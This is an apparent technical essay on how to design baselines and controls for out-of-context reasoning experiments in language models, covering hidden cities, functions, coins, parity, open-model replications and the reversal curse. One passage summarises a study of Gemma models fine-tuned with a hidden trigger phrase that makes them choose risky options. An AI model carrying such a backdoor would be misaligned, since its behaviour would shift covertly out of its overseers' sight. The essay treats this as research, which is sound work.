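A high baseline doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model relies on the same cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* notes that a model that can exploit the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it also has the question. If the untrained model scores 50% and the fine-tuned model 90%, the fine-tuned model may know the answer 90% of the time, and the 40-point gap would then understate what it learned.

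The untrained model is a poor baseline for free answers because it mostly refuses, and discarding the refusals doesn't fix this. If 98 of 100 replies are refusals, the estimate depends on only two answers, which may not be typical.

Asking for a single letter avoids most refusals, but a tendency to refuse may still lower the measured probabilities. If the untrained model puts 40% of its probability on words that begin an apology, only 60% is left for the five letters, and a model with no preference among them would score 12% instead of 20%. The researchers describe using the letter's unadjusted probability as the score. Dividing it by the total for the five letters would remove this effect.

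For free answers, they instead used the shuffled-question baseline, which is how often the fine-tuned model outputs "Paris" when the question is about other labels. Refusals are much less of a problem here because the model has been trained to answer questions about coded cities.

### Three imaginary models

Imagine three models that answer the free question about each label. One always says "Paris". Another has learned which five cities are hidden but not which label belongs to which, so it names each of them 20% of the time. The last is always right. Each cell gives the percentage of replies from these three models, in that order:

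| Question about | "Paris" | "São Paulo" | "Tokyo" | "New York" | "Lagos" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 50337 (Paris) | 100 / 20 / 100 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 |
| City 93524 (São Paulo) | 100 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 100 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 |
| City 76881 (Tokyo) | 100 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 100 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 |
| City 67781 (New York) | 100 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 100 | 0 / 20 / 0 |
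| City 59894 (Lagos) | 100 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 100 |

A model's score is the average of the diagonal, where label and answer match. The baseline for Paris comes from reading down the "Paris" column, and the overall baseline is the average over the five columns. One can leave the matching question out of each column or keep it in:

| Model | Score | Baseline without the matching question | Baseline with it |
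|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "Paris" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Knows the cities but not the labels | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The model that always says "Paris" scores 100% on City 50337, but its baseline there is also 100%, so it correctly gets no credit.

*Connecting the Dots* is inconsistent about whether the matching question belongs in the average. It describes asking about "random other variable names" in one place, which leaves the question out, but elsewhere it describes the probability of an answer "regardless of what the prompt is", which suggests keeping it in. It also states that, in a companion task with 19 hidden functions, the baseline is 1/19 if the model always gives one of the 19 valid answers. That is true of every such model only if the matching question is included, because a perfect model would otherwise have a baseline of zero. The researchers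 therefore probably included it.

The choice changes the size of the gap but not its sign. With $S$ for the score and $B$ for the baseline,

$$B_{\text{with}} = \tfrac{1}{5}S + \tfrac{4}{5}B_{\text{without}}, \qquad S - B_{\text{with}} = \tfrac{4}{5}\,(S - B_{\text{without}})$$

Including the matching question makes the apparent gain one fifth smaller. With 19 hidden items the reduction would be only about 5%.

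The paper plots the baseline for the 56% result in a chart but doesn't print the number. The same arithmetic gives its possible range. The other 44% of replies were wrong. If they all named one of the other four hidden cities, the baseline without the matching question would be 44/4 = 11%. If they all named places outside the five, such as London or Cairo, it would be zero. With the matching question included, the range is 11% to 20%. The models therefore beat their baseline by at least 36 points, so a general tendency to name the five cities can't explain the result.

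We can't do this kind of calculation for the 57% on food, because its baseline comes from a different model. The paper does report that the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models consistently beat the baseline on these questions, and that GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 overall.

### When shuffled questions are too strict or too lenient

The baseline denies credit to the model that knows the cities but not the labels. It would also be too strict if two hidden cities were easy to confuse. If the researchers had hidden both Paris and London, a model that had learned only "north-western Europe" would give both names to both labels, raising each city's baseline. The higher baselines would be reasonable for a test of exact identification, but they would hide partial learning.

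Irrelevant replies lower the baseline, which the researchers say makes it more forgiving. Suppose a model that doesn't know the labels outputs "London", an irrelevant reply, half the time. Its score and its baseline both fall from 20% to 10%, so the gap between them is still zero. A low baseline alone therefore doesn't create false evidence of learning.

The test is lenient mainly because the hidden cities are far apart. A model that has learned only the continent for each label, and then names a famous city there, could answer "Paris", "Tokyo" and "New York" correctly without ever giving those names for the wrong labels. Its score would be high and its baseline close to zero. The shuffled questions show that the answer depends on the label, but not how precisely the model has located the city. The experiment therefore also needs the nearby capitals, which a model can't tell apart by continent.

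### Putting the documents in the prompt

For their third comparison, the researchers put training documents in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it, a setup known as in-context learning. They tried 10, 100 and 200 documents and reported the best of the three results. To make the documents as informative as possible, they chose ones about the hidden city in question and the most populous known cities.

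GPT-3.5 failed to beat the baseline because it couldn't use the information in the documents, rather than because it had too little. Its performance hardly improved between 10 and 200 documents, and ten may already be enough to locate the city. If five of them give distances in varied directions, a solver with a perfect map could place the city to within about 100 km. The model might do better with a chain of thought, which the researchers left for future work to test.

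The failure is therefore weak evidence about learning from fine-tuning. The failure depends on the model, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in early trials with documents in the prompt. Fine-tuning is also not generally the stronger way to learn. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) gave models the same information in context and through fine-tuning, and found that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly.

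The comparison also doesn't measure the prior, which is how often the model would say "Paris" without seeing the distances. If the model reads 200 distances and fails to say "Paris", that shows only that it can't combine them. We still need the other two baselines to measure the prior.

The in-context baseline is most useful as evidence about when the inference happens. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer by one of the experiment's authors, suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases could be said to happen during training. GPT-3.5 failed when the documents were in its prompt, which fits this view only if using a memorised document is at least as hard as using one in the prompt. A current model that could reason in writing would very likely identify Paris from ten of these documents, but that would not be evidence against the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 having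 learned the city during training.

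## Hidden functions and biased coins: comparing models trained on different answers

Cities are difficult to use as hidden facts because some, like Paris, are much better known than others, like Lyon, and researchers can't change that. Numbers are easier to control. A researcher can choose the hidden number at random, or train one group of models on a hidden value of 0.7 and another on 0.8 while keeping almost everything else the same. *Connecting the Dots* includes tasks that do this with arithmetic functions, biased coins and variables that equal 0 or 1.

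### Nineteen functions with meaningless names

The functions task has 19 simple hidden rules that take a whole number as input. Examples include adding 5, subtracting 1, tripling the number, dividing it by 3 and rounding down, and testing whether it is even. Some rules combine two steps, as in 3x + 2. Each rule has a name made of six random lowercase letters, such as "kwoats", and the researchers drew new names for each of their ten GPT-3.5 runs. They used only names that split into three tokens, to reduce the effect of differences in tokenization.

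A typical training document is a few lines of Python code that apply one function to one number between −99 and 98, followed by the output. Suppose the code applies "kwoats" to −75 and the output is −19. The function could divide by 4 and round down, or it could add 56. The model has to combine several documents to tell which it does.

Half of the 96,000 documents are single calls like this one, about 13 for every combination of function and input. A model could therefore do well on the training task by memorising 198 outputs for each function. To test for more than memorisation, the researchers asked the model what the function computes, which no training document asks. They then ran the code it wrote in reply and checked the code's outputs on a range of inputs.

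The shuffled-question baseline is about 1/19 for definitions but would be much higher for some other questions. A model that guesses the remainder after division by 2 is right half the time, so when the researchers test outputs, they compare against the outputs for other inputs.

The fine-tuned models could define most of the simple functions, but they struggled with two-step rules such as 3x + 2. GPT-3.5 also beat the baseline on this task without fine-tuning when the researchers put documents in its prompt. It failed to beat the baseline this way in the city task, which suggested that the inference there happened during training, but that argument doesn't apply to the function task.

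### Constants the model has probably not practised

Random names prevent a model from recalling the answer, but the functions themselves are familiar. Pretraining text must contain many examples of adding 5, and a model may more easily recognise a rule that appeared often in that text.

There is good evidence that familiarity helps models apply a rule. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 computed (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, correctly 33% of the time, and the rarer (7/5)x + 31 correctly 0% of the time. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that the open model GPT-J-6B did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that appeared more often in its pretraining text. Later models are much better at rare tasks, but OpenAI's o1 still showed a trace of the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports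 that o1 formed a common kind of acronym correctly 100% of the time and a rare kind 99.9% of the time, but used far more tokens on the rare kind.

To make the functions less familiar, the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 functions that each added or subtracted a random constant between −1,000 and 1,000. They also widened the input range to between −1,999 and 1,998 so that the functions' outputs would overlap more. The fine-tuned models could still define and invert functions such as x + 883.

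A lucky guess is unlikely to explain that result, because the range contains about 2,000 whole numbers. Memorising outputs would not have been enough either. With the same number of documents as before, each function has about 2,400 single calls spread over 3,998 possible inputs, so more than half the inputs never appear in a single call to that function.

However, x + 883 is an imperfect example, because it was one of the functions for which the researchers included extra training documents in both versions of the task. These documents apply one function to another's output or add two outputs together. The researchers did not train the models to define x + 883, but x − 851, which appeared only in single calls, would be a stricter test. Seven of the 20 constants are also below 100, and for those, familiarity remains a plausible explanation.

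The large constants also make the inference easier in one respect. All 20 functions add or subtract a fixed number, and a model that has learned this needs only one document to find the constant. For example, if an input of 100 gives 983, the function is x + 883. So this version controls better for familiarity but is a weaker test of whether a model can combine evidence from many documents.

One reader argued in a comment on a forum post about *Connecting the Dots* that unfamiliar constants do not remove pretraining knowledge at all, because a model can already write about "x − 176" even if it has never seen that expression. On this view, fine-tuning only has to connect the random name to a concept the model can already represent. Wang and colleagues proposed much the same explanation after retesting functions on a newer model. The explanation is probably right, and it is a fair reason to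 doubt that "reasoning" is the best word for what happens. The control still works, though, because nothing in pretraining could have connected the random name to x + 883.

### Why x − 1 worked and x + 5 did not

Fine-tuned models correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having learned x + 5. Both functions appeared only in single calls, so extra practice can't explain the gap.

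For x + 5, the models often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. They seem to have learned that the function adds a small number, but these answers still count as wrong. Some random names also led to irrelevant replies. For example, a name beginning with "py" sometimes produced the kind of text Python prints to identify a function in memory. The researchers suggest these as possible causes, along with noise, but do not know which is right.

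Familiarity is another possible explanation. "n − 1" is very common in code, and a model that has learned only that the output is close to the input may default to it. If so, it should also answer "x − 1" for other functions with small constants, which would show up in its answers to the shuffled questions.

A model can also learn to compute a function but fail to describe it. In the discussion of the forum post, one of the paper's authors compared how well each model computed a function on inputs outside the training range with how often it defined the function correctly. The correlation was only about 0.16. For 1.75x, one model got 82% of the outputs right on such inputs, but its definitions included 2x, 2.8x and 3.5x. So a wrong definition is weak evidence that the model failed to learn the function.

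### Coins with a bias of 0.7 or 0.8

In the coins task, the hidden fact is a probability. Each model learned about four coins, called KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. Two were fair, one favored heads and one favored tails by the same amount. The researchers split the models into two matched training arms, half trained with a bias of 0.7 and half with a bias of 0.8.

The arms' training sets differ very little. Each set has 6,000 documents, 1,500 for each of four coins, and each document gives the result of one flip in one of 15 formats. A coin with a bias of 0.8 lands on its favored side in 1,200 documents, and one with a bias of 0.7 does so in 1,050. Changing the bias of both biased coins from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore alters the result in only 300 documents, or 5% of the training set.

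The researchers also changed which coin had which bias from run to run, in case a model associated one of the names with heads. Including a coin that favors tails helps too, because models can favor heads in general. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favored heads. Models without chat training generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Before any fine-tuning, such a model could seem to have learned that a coin lands heads 70% of the time.

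After training the models, the researchers asked them whether a coin flipped 100 times was more likely to have landed heads 70 times or 80 times, and asked the same about tails. All the models preferred 80, whichever bias they had been trained on. Scoring only each model's preferred answer gives an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, because the models trained on 0.8 were right and those trained on 0.7 were wrong.

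The strength of the preference shows what this count misses. Let $a$ be the average probability of the answer "80" among models trained on 0.8, and $b$ the same average among models trained on 0.7. If the score is the probability of the right answer, averaged over both arms, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Any general tendency to answer "80" raises $a$ and $b$ together and cancels out of the score. If $a$ were 75% and $b$ were 65%, the score would be only 55%, but the 10-point difference between the arms would have to come from the training data or from random variation between runs.

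To check that the difference between the models was not random variation, the researchers tried to identify the bias each model had been trained on from the strength of its preference. They were right for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Even if they chose the cut-off that sorted the models best, a random ranking would do this well only about once in 10,000 tries for the GPT-3.5 models and once in 70 for the GPT-4 models. The GPT-4 evidence is weaker because there are so few of those models.

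The test of whether a model can tell a biased coin from a fair one has its own control. The researchers compared how often a model called biased coins biased with how often it called fair coins biased, so a model that called every coin biased would get no credit. GPT-3.5 failed this test, although it beat the baseline on questions about which side a coin favored. GPT-4 did very well on both.

### Why it takes at least 122 flips

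A coin with a bias of 0.7 can easily land heads eight times in ten, so a model that retained only a few documents could not reliably distinguish a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, each equally likely, and someone has to decide which after seeing $n$ flips. The order of the flips carries no information, so the best rule is to count the heads and answer 0.8 if the count reaches some cut-off. The expected count is $0.7n$ for one coin and $0.8n$ for the other, with standard deviations of

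$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 \times n} \approx 0.458\sqrt{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 \times n} = 0.4\sqrt{n}$$

For large $n$ the counts roughly follow a bell curve, which has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average and 10% more than 1.28 below it. To keep both kinds of error at 10%, the cut-off must therefore be 1.28 standard deviations above the lower average and 1.28 below the higher one. The two averages are $0.1n$ apart, so

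$$0.1n = 1.28\,(0.458 + 0.4)\sqrt{n}, \qquad \sqrt{n} \approx 11, \qquad n \approx 121$$

The researchers used exact binomial probabilities to calculate that telling a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin with an error rate of 10% takes 122 flips. With that many flips, the best rule is to answer 0.8 when there are at least 92 heads. This rule is wrong about 11% of the time for the 0.7 coin and 9% for the 0.8 coin, which averages to just under 10%. An error rate of 5% takes 200 flips.

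Statisticians call this number the sample complexity of the problem, and *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives a general formula for it, accurate up to a constant factor. The number rises quickly as the biases get closer. By the same approximation, telling a bias of 0.75 from one of 0.8 would take about 460 flips.

The models had far more evidence than they needed, since training went through all 1,500 flips of each coin four times. At least 122 of those flips, from either biased coin, must have influenced a model whose bias the researchers could identify 90% of the time. This limit is uncertain because a success rate based on 24 models is imprecise. If the true rate for GPT-3.5 were 80%, which a result of 22 out of 24 doesn't rule out, about 52 flips would be enough. Even so, a few memorised documents could not explain the result.

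### Models that learned too strong a bias

The models' predictions in the training formats showed that they had learned more extreme biases than the data contained. On average, they predicted a bias of about 0.82 for coins with a bias of 0.7, and about 0.97 for coins with a bias of 0.8.

This may be why every model preferred "80". If a model has learned 0.82 from a 0.7 coin, choosing "80" over "70" is a fairly accurate report of its own prediction. The researchers rescored the answers using the learned biases instead of the true ones, but the results were inconclusive. Scores on the two-option question did not change, while scores for writing out the probability fell for GPT-3.5 and rose for GPT-4.

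The cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier chat training may have made their predictions too extreme, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service did something they could not see. The four passes through the data may also have contributed, since *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models give their answers higher probabilities after more passes. But models can overshoot without fine-tuning. When Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed open models a series of flips in the prompt in *BayesBench*, the larger ones often pushed their predictions too far toward 0 or 1. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can also make probabilities more accurate, based on 12 models trained to sample from stated distributions.

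Comparing matched arms can still detect learning when models overshoot, as long as the two arms give different results. If both biases had come out at 0.99, the comparison would have shown no difference, even though the models had learned which way each coin leaned.

### What matched arms need

A comparison between arms works only for questions whose right answer differs between them, as another task in *Connecting the Dots* shows. The researchers trained each model on two unnamed functions from a set of five, and used every possible pair. When they asked which functions the model could have been using, they could compare its answer with how often models chose those functions in general. The models beat this baseline, although their scores were low. But when the researchers asked how many functions there were, the right answer was two in every run, so they had to use the untrained model as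 the baseline instead.

The main drawback of matched arms is cost. The coins task took 32 runs to compare two biases. The researchers trained fewer GPT-4 models than GPT-3.5 models to save money, and left GPT-4 out of the functions task. With open models and cheaper training, researchers can afford more arms, including ones trained with random rewards.

### Random zeros and ones

The parity task comes closest to removing the prior altogether. Each model learns about eight variables with random five-letter names, four set to 1 and four set to 0. Each training document gives the remainder when the sum of four to six of the variables is divided by 2 (0 if the sum is even, 1 if it is odd).

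Pretraining can't favor the right answer, because neither 0 nor 1 is a more natural value for a name like "HKDHS". A model may still favor "1", but it would then be right about four variables and wrong about the other four, so any fixed preference gives the right values an average probability of 50%. After training on 32,000 documents, the GPT-3.5 models gave them an average of 80%.

That 50% applies only if the model always answers 0 or 1. Some fine-tuned models gave answers of the wrong type to other questions about the variables, such as a number where the question asked for "True" or "False". Such answers can push a score below 50% even if the model has learned something. For their overall comparisons, the researchers therefore rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 100%.

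A single document can reveal a variable's value, because the same variable can appear more than once in a sum and two copies always add up to an even number. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. About 18% of the five-variable sums reveal a value this way, or about 6% of all documents if the three lengths are equally common. A model might therefore learn some values without combining documents, although it could not have known them from pretraining.

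Arbitrary values also limit what the test can show. A model that infers City 50337 is Paris can use what it already knows to name a French dish, but it learned nothing in pretraining that depends on whether HKDHS is 1. So the researchers could ask only for the value or for simple operations on it, such as dividing it by 3 or using it to choose between two words.

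## Repeating the hidden-city test on open models

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues could see their models' answers through OpenAI's interface, but not what fine-tuning had changed inside the models. They repeated only one of their five tasks on an open model, Meta's Llama 3. Evans's 2026 reading list, in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, includes only one later repeat of the city test, which Wang and colleagues ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Another followed in 2026, on OLMo 3. Because Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 are both open, the researchers could choose which weights to train and which stage of pretraining to start from, and both choices affected whether the test succeeded.

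### Training a small part of the network

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a list of numbers (3,840 in Gemma 3 12B) that later layers use. Part of each layer, called the MLP block, processes each token separately by multiplying its activation by large matrices of weights.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it:

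$$\text{output} = Wx + s\,BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The last matrix in one of Gemma's MLP blocks has about 59 million numbers. Wang and colleagues used adapters of rank 64, so $A$ reduces the input to 64 numbers and $B$ expands those to 3,840. Together, $A$ and $B$ have only 1.2 million numbers, and they can change the output in at most 64 independent directions.

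A steering vector is even simpler, a fixed list of 3,840 numbers that researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer. Wang and colleagues trained these vectors directly on the city and function documents, with the rest of the model frozen, and added them only at the tokens of the random label.

| What training could change | Trainable numbers | Naming Tokyo | Describing 3x + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
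| Adapters in every layer | roughly 175 million | negligible success | negligible success |
| An adapter in one layer | 1.2 million | some success in layers 14–16 | high accuracy in early and some middle layers |
| One vector at the label's tokens | 3,840 | some success in layers 14–16 | success in early layers |

The top row is surprising because adapters in every layer can do anything an adapter in one layer can do, if the rest stay at zero. So the failure must come from the solution that training found. The researchers suggest that a single-layer adapter does better because it is less prone to overfitting. With 175 million adjustable numbers, training can probably fit the distances without using what Gemma knows about Tokyo.

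A researcher who tried only the usual setup, with adapters in every layer, could have concluded that Gemma can't do this task at all. Wang and colleagues tried many layers and then concentrated on the best one for each task (layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 2 for 3x + 2). This can overestimate Gemma's accuracy, because the best of several dozen scores will be high partly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the success for Tokyo, which appeared in three adjacent layers with five training runs each, but a fresh set of runs at layer 15 would give a fairer estimate of the accuracy.

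### An adapter that acts like a vector

To find out what the single-layer adapters had learned, the researchers measured what each one added to the activations. They used 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and compared the 40 additions by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Almost all of the 780 pairs had a similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have used 64 directions but used only one, much like a steering vector. When the researchers extracted that direction and added it to the original model as a constant vector, the model could still describe the hidden function, though less reliably.

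They infer that the model already represents the hidden concept, and that other parts of the network use that representation for many tasks. Fine-tuning then only has to push the activations toward that representation. This would explain why a model trained only on distances can answer a question about food.

### One city per model

Wang and colleagues trained each model on one hidden city, instead of the five in each training set of the original experiment. This makes the internal changes easier to study, but it removes the shuffled-question baseline, because there is no second label whose documents imply a different city.

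The researchers compare their results with those of the model before fine-tuning, but this doesn't control for the general effects of fine-tuning, such as making the model more likely to name any famous place. A model changed in this way might answer "Tokyo" for any code. The Trafalgar result is a specific reason for concern, since the adapter pushed in the same direction on a passage with no coded city in it. Cosine similarity ignores size, so the push may have been much weaker on that passage.

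A quick check would be to ask the model about a code that never appeared in training. But if it answered "Tokyo" again, we couldn't tell whether it had inferred Tokyo from the distances and applied the answer too widely, or had just become more likely to name big cities. Distinguishing the two requires another fine-tuning run with the same layer and the same number of documents, but with distances that imply a different city, such as Lagos. If that model rarely answers "Tokyo", the distances were responsible for the first model's "Tokyo" answers.

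The steering vector trained for Tokyo needs the same comparison. It also can't show that a model has learned which label means Tokyo, because the researchers decide where to add it. If they added it at the tokens of another label, the model would presumably identify that label's city as Tokyo too.

An earlier report on the same model shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. *Interim Research Report Mechanisms of Awareness* describes Gemma models trained to choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The researchers then asked the models whether they had such a hidden trigger. In one version of the experiment, these models said yes more often than a comparison model whose training data did not link the trigger to risk, but only as often as the untrained model, so the difference may not reflect self-knowledge. Perhaps fine-tuning in general lowered the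 rate of yes answers and training on a real trigger offset this. The researchers suggested that Gemma is too small, or that the result was luck, because fine-tuning shifts answers somewhat at random and sometimes moves them in the expected direction.

### Different vectors, similar answers

If fine-tuning simply made the label "City 12345" look like "London" to the rest of the network, one could calculate the right vector without any training:

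$$v_{\text{naive}} = \text{average activation at "London"} - \text{average activation at "City 12345"}$$

Wang and colleagues tried this for cities and functions, and in early layers it worked well on the test questions. This is strong evidence for part of their account, because the calculation uses no distances. Everything the model needs to get from the vector to a correct answer must therefore come from pretraining.

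But the vectors learned in training had very low cosine similarity to the calculated ones. In the function task, the vector learned for a function was no closer to that function's calculated vector than to those of other functions. Five training runs on the same function also produced vectors with low similarity to one another.

So the simplest version of the account, in which the label ends up with a copy of London's activation, is wrong. A looser version survives if many different vectors have the same effect on later layers. The interim report suggests this after finding a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between two vectors that both made Gemma choose safe options. (That is still far from chance, since two random vectors of this length typically have a similarity of about 0.016.)

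The looser version is harder to test because no single vector counts as the right one. There is some direct evidence for cautious behavior, since the words that the adapter's vector most favored included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" in several languages. The Tokyo vector most favored fragments such as "teger" and "URI", with nothing about Japan, so the only evidence that it leads to a concept of Tokyo is the model's answers.

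### Starting from neighbouring checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. OLMo 3's developers released hundreds of them from pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these to run the same fine-tuning from successive checkpoints.

Their location documents cover a single city, as in the Gemma experiment, and their function documents are short programs like the original ones. After training, they ask the model to name the city, answer further questions about it, and describe the function in words and in code.

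Fine-tuning worked from some checkpoints and failed from others nearby, with no steady improvement as pretraining went on. The paper shows these accuracies only as curves, but gives figures for similar swings in tests that used prompts without fine-tuning. In one test, the prompt contained arithmetic problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 got 81% of these final problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

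In another prompting test, similar to the hidden-city one, the researchers gave the model about 90 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, without naming him. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, the model could name him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required using his identity, such as who his doctor was, still swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. A model can apparently identify the hidden person without being able to use that identity to answer other questions, so a wrong answer to the food question in the city test does not show that the model failed to identify the city.

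### Could the swings be noise?

The researchers tested several dull explanations:

- Scores might jump around on every test. On ten ordinary datasets they stayed stable across pretraining.
- Accuracy can turn a small change in probability into a large change in score. The swings remained when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.
- Some checkpoints might follow the answer format badly. Most of the tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so format matters little.
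- A single training step might be enough to flip the behavior. Taking one more step hardly changed the probabilities, even with a very high learning rate.
- Each checkpoint might be a random wobble around a stable average. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

These are good checks, but they concern the prompting tests. Fine-tuning adds more randomness, and the researchers averaged only four random seeds. If each run from a checkpoint had an even chance of complete success or complete failure, the average of four would have a standard error of 25 percentage points. Two checkpoints with the same ability would then typically differ by about 35 points, so one dip in the city or function curve is weak evidence of a drop in ability. More runs from a few of the good and bad checkpoints would show how much of the difference between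 them is due to chance.

Some of it probably is, because the prompting results helped predict the outcome of other training. The researchers picked one checkpoint that had done well on the prompting tests and one that had done badly, then gave both the same training in mathematics. The first scored 36.3% on difficult science questions and the second 29.8%, although the second had seen 400 billion more tokens of pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, also found that longer pretraining can worsen results after fine-tuning, though they describe a gradual decline rather than sudden swings.

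Wen and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the representations of cities and functions "might suddenly break or recover" during pretraining. Mehri and Schütze's method could test this explanation. A researcher could measure how well a linear classifier predicts a city's location from the model's activations at each checkpoint, before fine-tuning, and see whether its accuracy drops at the checkpoints where the city test fails.

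### What this means for baselines

Suppose a researcher tests whether models need nearby cities in the fine-tuning data, and gets 60% correct with them and 5% without. If the two runs started from different checkpoints, the 55-point difference may come from the checkpoints instead of the nearby cities. Runs being compared therefore have to start from the same checkpoint, not just the same model family. The baseline without fine-tuning must also use that checkpoint, since how often a model guesses "Tokyo" may change during pretraining too.

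One negative result is weak evidence about a family of models. If fine-tuning fails on half of all checkpoints, a researcher who tries only one has a 50% chance of missing the ability. Testing five widely spaced checkpoints would reduce this to about 3% if their results were independent. The researcher should report all five results, because reporting only the best would exaggerate the ability.

This also makes the original results somewhat less certain. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the ten GPT-3.5 runs all started from the same released model, so their error bars don't measure how much results would vary with an earlier or later checkpoint. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 is probably too consistent across tasks to be explained by which checkpoints were released, but two models are a small sample for a claim about scale.

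### Does attaching a label count as learning?

The steering-vector results are relevant to an objection raised in the comments on Treutlein and colleagues' forum post, that a model can already represent "x − 176" before fine-tuning. According to the commenter, early layers process the random name, somewhat later layers represent the function, and the remaining layers use that representation to derive conclusions. In this account, only the connection between the name and the function is missing before fine-tuning, and each training document strengthens it a little. The commenter therefore doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for the results.

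One of the paper's authors agreed that such explanations were possible, but pointed out that models learn to predict the training data much more reliably than they learn to state the hidden fact. If training only connected the label to the right concept, models should gain both abilities together. Gemma's failure with adapters in every layer supports the author's point, if those adapters did learn the training task. In that case, connecting the label to a known concept is one way to fit the documents, and models may learn another.

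The post gives two further reasons to think the mechanism is not just a new embedding (the list of numbers a model stores for each token). Models recognised a label even when a leading space changed how it split into tokens, and they could pick the right label when given its value. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the question lists the candidate labels and the model could compare the vectors attached to them. It would be harder to explain in this way how a model produced the label without a list to choose from.

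In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues isolate the disputed step by training only the embeddings of new tokens. They train on statements such as "a < b" and "b < c", then test relations like "a < c". The rest of the network can't change, so any ability to combine the statements must come from pretraining.

Evans's suggestion that some of the reasoning happens during training is based on the idea that the model is finding a compact way to represent many documents. A later reviewer in the forum discussion of *Connecting the Dots* came close to combining the two positions. The reviewer wrote that the result seems natural in hindsight, because the general solution is simpler than memorising every example and training can find it if the model already has a suitable representation. The reviewer admitted that they would not have predicted the result.

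Much of this disagreement is about the word "reasoning". Even on the commenter's account, the connection comes from the fine-tuning data, though it amounts to only about 12 bits of information, enough to pick one city out of the roughly 3,500 with more than 100,000 people. Once the model has picked the city, the country, the language and the food all come from pretraining. Correct answers about these show that the model can use the connection, but they should not count as several separate things learned from the distances.

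Another commenter worried that such connections could accumulate. Once training has linked a label to a concept, later training could build on that link, and then on the links that follow, until the model has learned ideas that appear in none of its documents. The one-city experiments can't test this. A possible test is to hide a second fact that a model could infer only after working out the first, such as the meaning of a code for a region defined entirely by other coded cities.

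## Invented and false facts: training on what the model cannot already know

Researchers can avoid much of the bias toward popular answers such as "Paris" by choosing facts that pretraining doesn't help with. They can invent a fact, such as who directed a film that doesn't exist, so the model has nothing to recall. Or they can train the model on a false statement, for example that a university in Ankara has its headquarters in Glasgow, so that the answer it recalls from pretraining counts as wrong.

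### Invented celebrities

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used invented celebrities to test whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and divided the pairs at random into three groups of 30. The training documents always give the name first for one group and the description first for another. The third group has documents in both orders, in case the model needs to see that facts can be reversed.

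Each fact appears in 30 wordings per order, which makes 3,600 documents. The researchers then tested the largest GPT-3 model on ten held-out wordings of each fact from the first two groups:

| Order in the training documents | Right answers, same order | Right answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

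Because the celebrities are invented, no earlier text links Daphne Barrington to the film, so a right answer would have to come from fine-tuning. The researchers also know the order used in every sentence about her that the model has seen. Knowing the order matters more here, because prior knowledge could hardly explain a score of zero.

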